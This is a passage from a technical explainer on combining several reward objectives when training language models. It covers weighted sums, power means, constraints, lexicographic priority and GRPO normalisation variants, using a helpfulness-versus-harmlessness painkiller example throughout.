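| Weighted sum, equal weights | Full answer, refusal or any mix of the two | None |
| Highest value of the lower average | Even mix of full answer and refusal | Independence |
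| Highest average of each response's lower score | Vague answer | Pareto indifference |
| Most helpfulness with average harmlessness of at least 0.3 | 70% full answer, 30% refusal | Independence and continuity |
| Strict priority for harmlessness | Refusal | Continuity |

The second and third rules differ only in the order of the calculation, as the two egalitarian rules for Ann and Ben did. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, set out the general form. If G is the list of total rewards in a run and f combines them into one number, the developer can maximize either

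average over runs of f(G), or f(average over runs of G)

They recommend the first when the result of a single run matters most, and the second when the policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate. A chatbot's harmlessness fits the first case because each user gets one response. Running costs fit the second because a cheap response makes up for an expensive one.

For f, many researchers use a power mean. With n positive scores x₁, …, xₙ, it is

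((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores matter more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Pitis relates this to Harsanyi's theorem by explaining that if p is anything other than 1, the objectives' scores and the combined score can't all be expected-utility functions.

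The choice of p can change which response is best. If the developer combines the scores within each response, the full answer and the refusal each get 0.5^(1/p), while the vague answer gets 0.4 for every p, so the vague answer is best when p is below about 0.76. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore changes the preferred response, and few developers could justify choosing one of these values over the other. Kim and colleagues suggest computing a small set of policies such that, for every p up to 1, at least one of them achieves a stated share of the best possible value. In a public health example, three policies were enough for a share of 60%. The people in charge can then compare how each policy affects patients of different ages and levels of education, which is easier than choosing p directly.

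Constraints are more familiar, since safety rules are often limits. But a limit on an average allows bad responses if enough good ones offset them. In the table, the model meets its harmlessness limit while giving the dangerous answer 70% of the time. A developer who wants every response to be acceptable has to apply the limit to each response.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares constraints with strict priority. It builds on a theorem Melvin Hausner published in 1954. An agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but perhaps not continuity, ranks lotteries by a list of expected utilities, and considers the second only when the first is tied. If one outcome is so bad that no ordinary gain justifies any chance of it, the list has two entries: the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the expected utility if the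 agent avoids it.

When objectives have strict priority, under mild conditions a single deterministic policy is best from every starting state, whereas with constraints the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on the starting state. However, Shakerinava and colleagues add that strict priority makes sense only when objectives can't be traded off, which may be uncommon.

Strict priority also works badly with learned scores. If one response has a harmlessness reward of 0.912 and another has 0.911, strict priority picks the first, however much more helpful the second is. Two scores from a neural network are almost never exactly equal, so helpfulness would hardly ever affect the choice. A developer who wants priority for safety should apply it to a coarse judgment, such as whether a response contains a dangerous dose.

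The most radical option is to stop asking raters for a complete ranking. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let raters call two options incomparable when each is better on some objective. They extend the Bradley–Terry model to four answers (first, second, equal or incomparable) and fit a separate utility for each objective. In their model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the utility gaps between the two options differ more across objectives. They also prove that no model with the properties they want has a loss that is convex in these gaps, so a developer can't count on finding the best fit. Even a good fit produces a set of policies that no other policy beats on every objective, and someone still has to choose which one to release.

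### Multi-objective training in 2025 and 2026

In practice, the training algorithm can change the weights that a developer has carefully chosen. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the standard method for several objectives, which is to compute the weighted sum of their rewards and then the advantage.

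Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that adding rewards before standardizing them loses information. Suppose two responses are each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one response scores 0 on both and the other scores 1 on only one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the other response scores 1 on both. *GDPO* instead standardizes each reward separately before adding them, which doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41. On a mathematics competition, this method raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another, compared with GRPO, and kept more responses short. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalizes each objective, to stop those with large scales from dominating.

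This makes training work better, but the weights are no longer fixed, because dividing each reward by its spread within the group makes its weight depend on the prompt. If the responses to one prompt have a spread of 0.3 in helpfulness and 0.01 in harmlessness, a point of harmlessness counts 30 times as much as a point of helpfulness. On a prompt where the spreads are equal, the two count the same. So a difference in harmlessness gets the most weight on prompts where the responses barely differ in harmlessness. A developer who cites Harsanyi to justify a fixed-weight sum and then trains this way is not optimizing that sum.

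Ordinary GRPO keeps the ratio between the objectives within a prompt, but changes how much each prompt counts. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.9 when their correlation is 0.8, and 0.63 when it is −0.8. The same gain in total reward therefore produces an advantage three times as large on prompts where the objectives conflict as on prompts where they agree. *CorrGRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO to normalize for correlation.

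Weights can also fail because one objective is easier than another. Liu and colleagues report that a model often concentrates on the easier reward, and that even very unequal weights may not prevent this. They therefore count the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. In their experiments, this improved the prioritized objective more than a larger weight did, and smaller adjustments to the weights then worked more as intended.

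It is natural to think that helpfulness is worth nothing in a dangerous response, so we might count it only in responses with a harmlessness score of at least 0.3. The full answer then scores 0, the refusal 1 − w and the vague answer 0.4, so the vague answer wins whenever w is above 0.6. No weighted sum of the original scores could make the vague answer win, so changing the weights can't reproduce the effect of this condition.

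Other methods change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) shows that with equal weights on a tool-use task, the reward for correct calls soon levelled off while the reward for the right format was still changing. It adjusts the weights to the stage of training, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* adjusts them to how far each objective has levelled off. Changing the weights can be a sensible way to reach a fixed goal faster. To check whether it has worked, the developer should score the finished model with the original weights.

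A developer can also pursue a goal that isn't a sum by changing the weights. Skalse and Abate note that a developer can follow the slope of any smooth function of the objectives' scores, and each small step then maximizes a weighted sum. For example, if the goal is the product of average helpfulness and average harmlessness, which are now 0.5 and 0.2, harmlessness should get 2.5 times the weight of helpfulness. Once harmlessness reaches 0.5, the weights should be equal if helpfulness is still 0.5.

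Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a related idea for power means of average rewards. They define a target region of acceptable scores, find the direction from the current scores to that region, and use that direction as the weights for the next round. They tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a p of 0.5. The table gives the distance from the target region, so lower is better. The comparison methods combine models already trained on single objectives, using fixed weights:

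| Objectives and their weights | Xiong and Singh | Averaging the models | Combining their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless 0.5, helpful 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.103 |
| Harmless 0.1, helpful 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.971 | 0.808 |
| Harmless 0.5, humorous 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.882 | 0.723 |
| Harmless 0.3, humorous 0.7 | 0.578 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

The gains are large for harmlessness and helpfulness but close to zero for harmlessness and humour, where combining probabilities does about as well. The comparison also favours the new method, because only that method aimed at the target region. Because the target concerns averages, a model could reach it with responses that are each unacceptable on one objective.

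### When fixed weights are justified

A developer should add reward models with fixed weights only if any two lotteries with the same average on every objective would be equally good. Asking about a few lotteries can show whether this is roughly true:

1. With the other objectives held constant, is a response with a score of 0.5 as good as a coin flip between scores of 0 and 1? If not, the developer should rescale that objective before adding it.
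2. Is a coin flip between a response that is good on both objectives and one that is bad on both as good as a coin flip between two responses that are each good on one? If not, the value of one objective depends on the other, and the reward should include that dependence.
3. Is there a score below which a response is unacceptable, however good the others are? If so, the developer should exclude such responses first and use weights only to choose among the rest.

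For an agent that acts over time, the objectives must also share a discount factor. The training algorithm must not change the weights on the reward models, or else the developer must check the finished model against the intended weighted sum.

Many pairs of objectives will pass. For example, clarity and brevity in a cover letter trade off smoothly, and a slightly wordy letter does no lasting damage. Helpfulness and harmlessness on the painkiller prompt probably fail the second question and may fail the third. For that prompt, the developer could first reject any response with a dangerous dose, then use fixed weights to balance detail against caution in the remaining responses.
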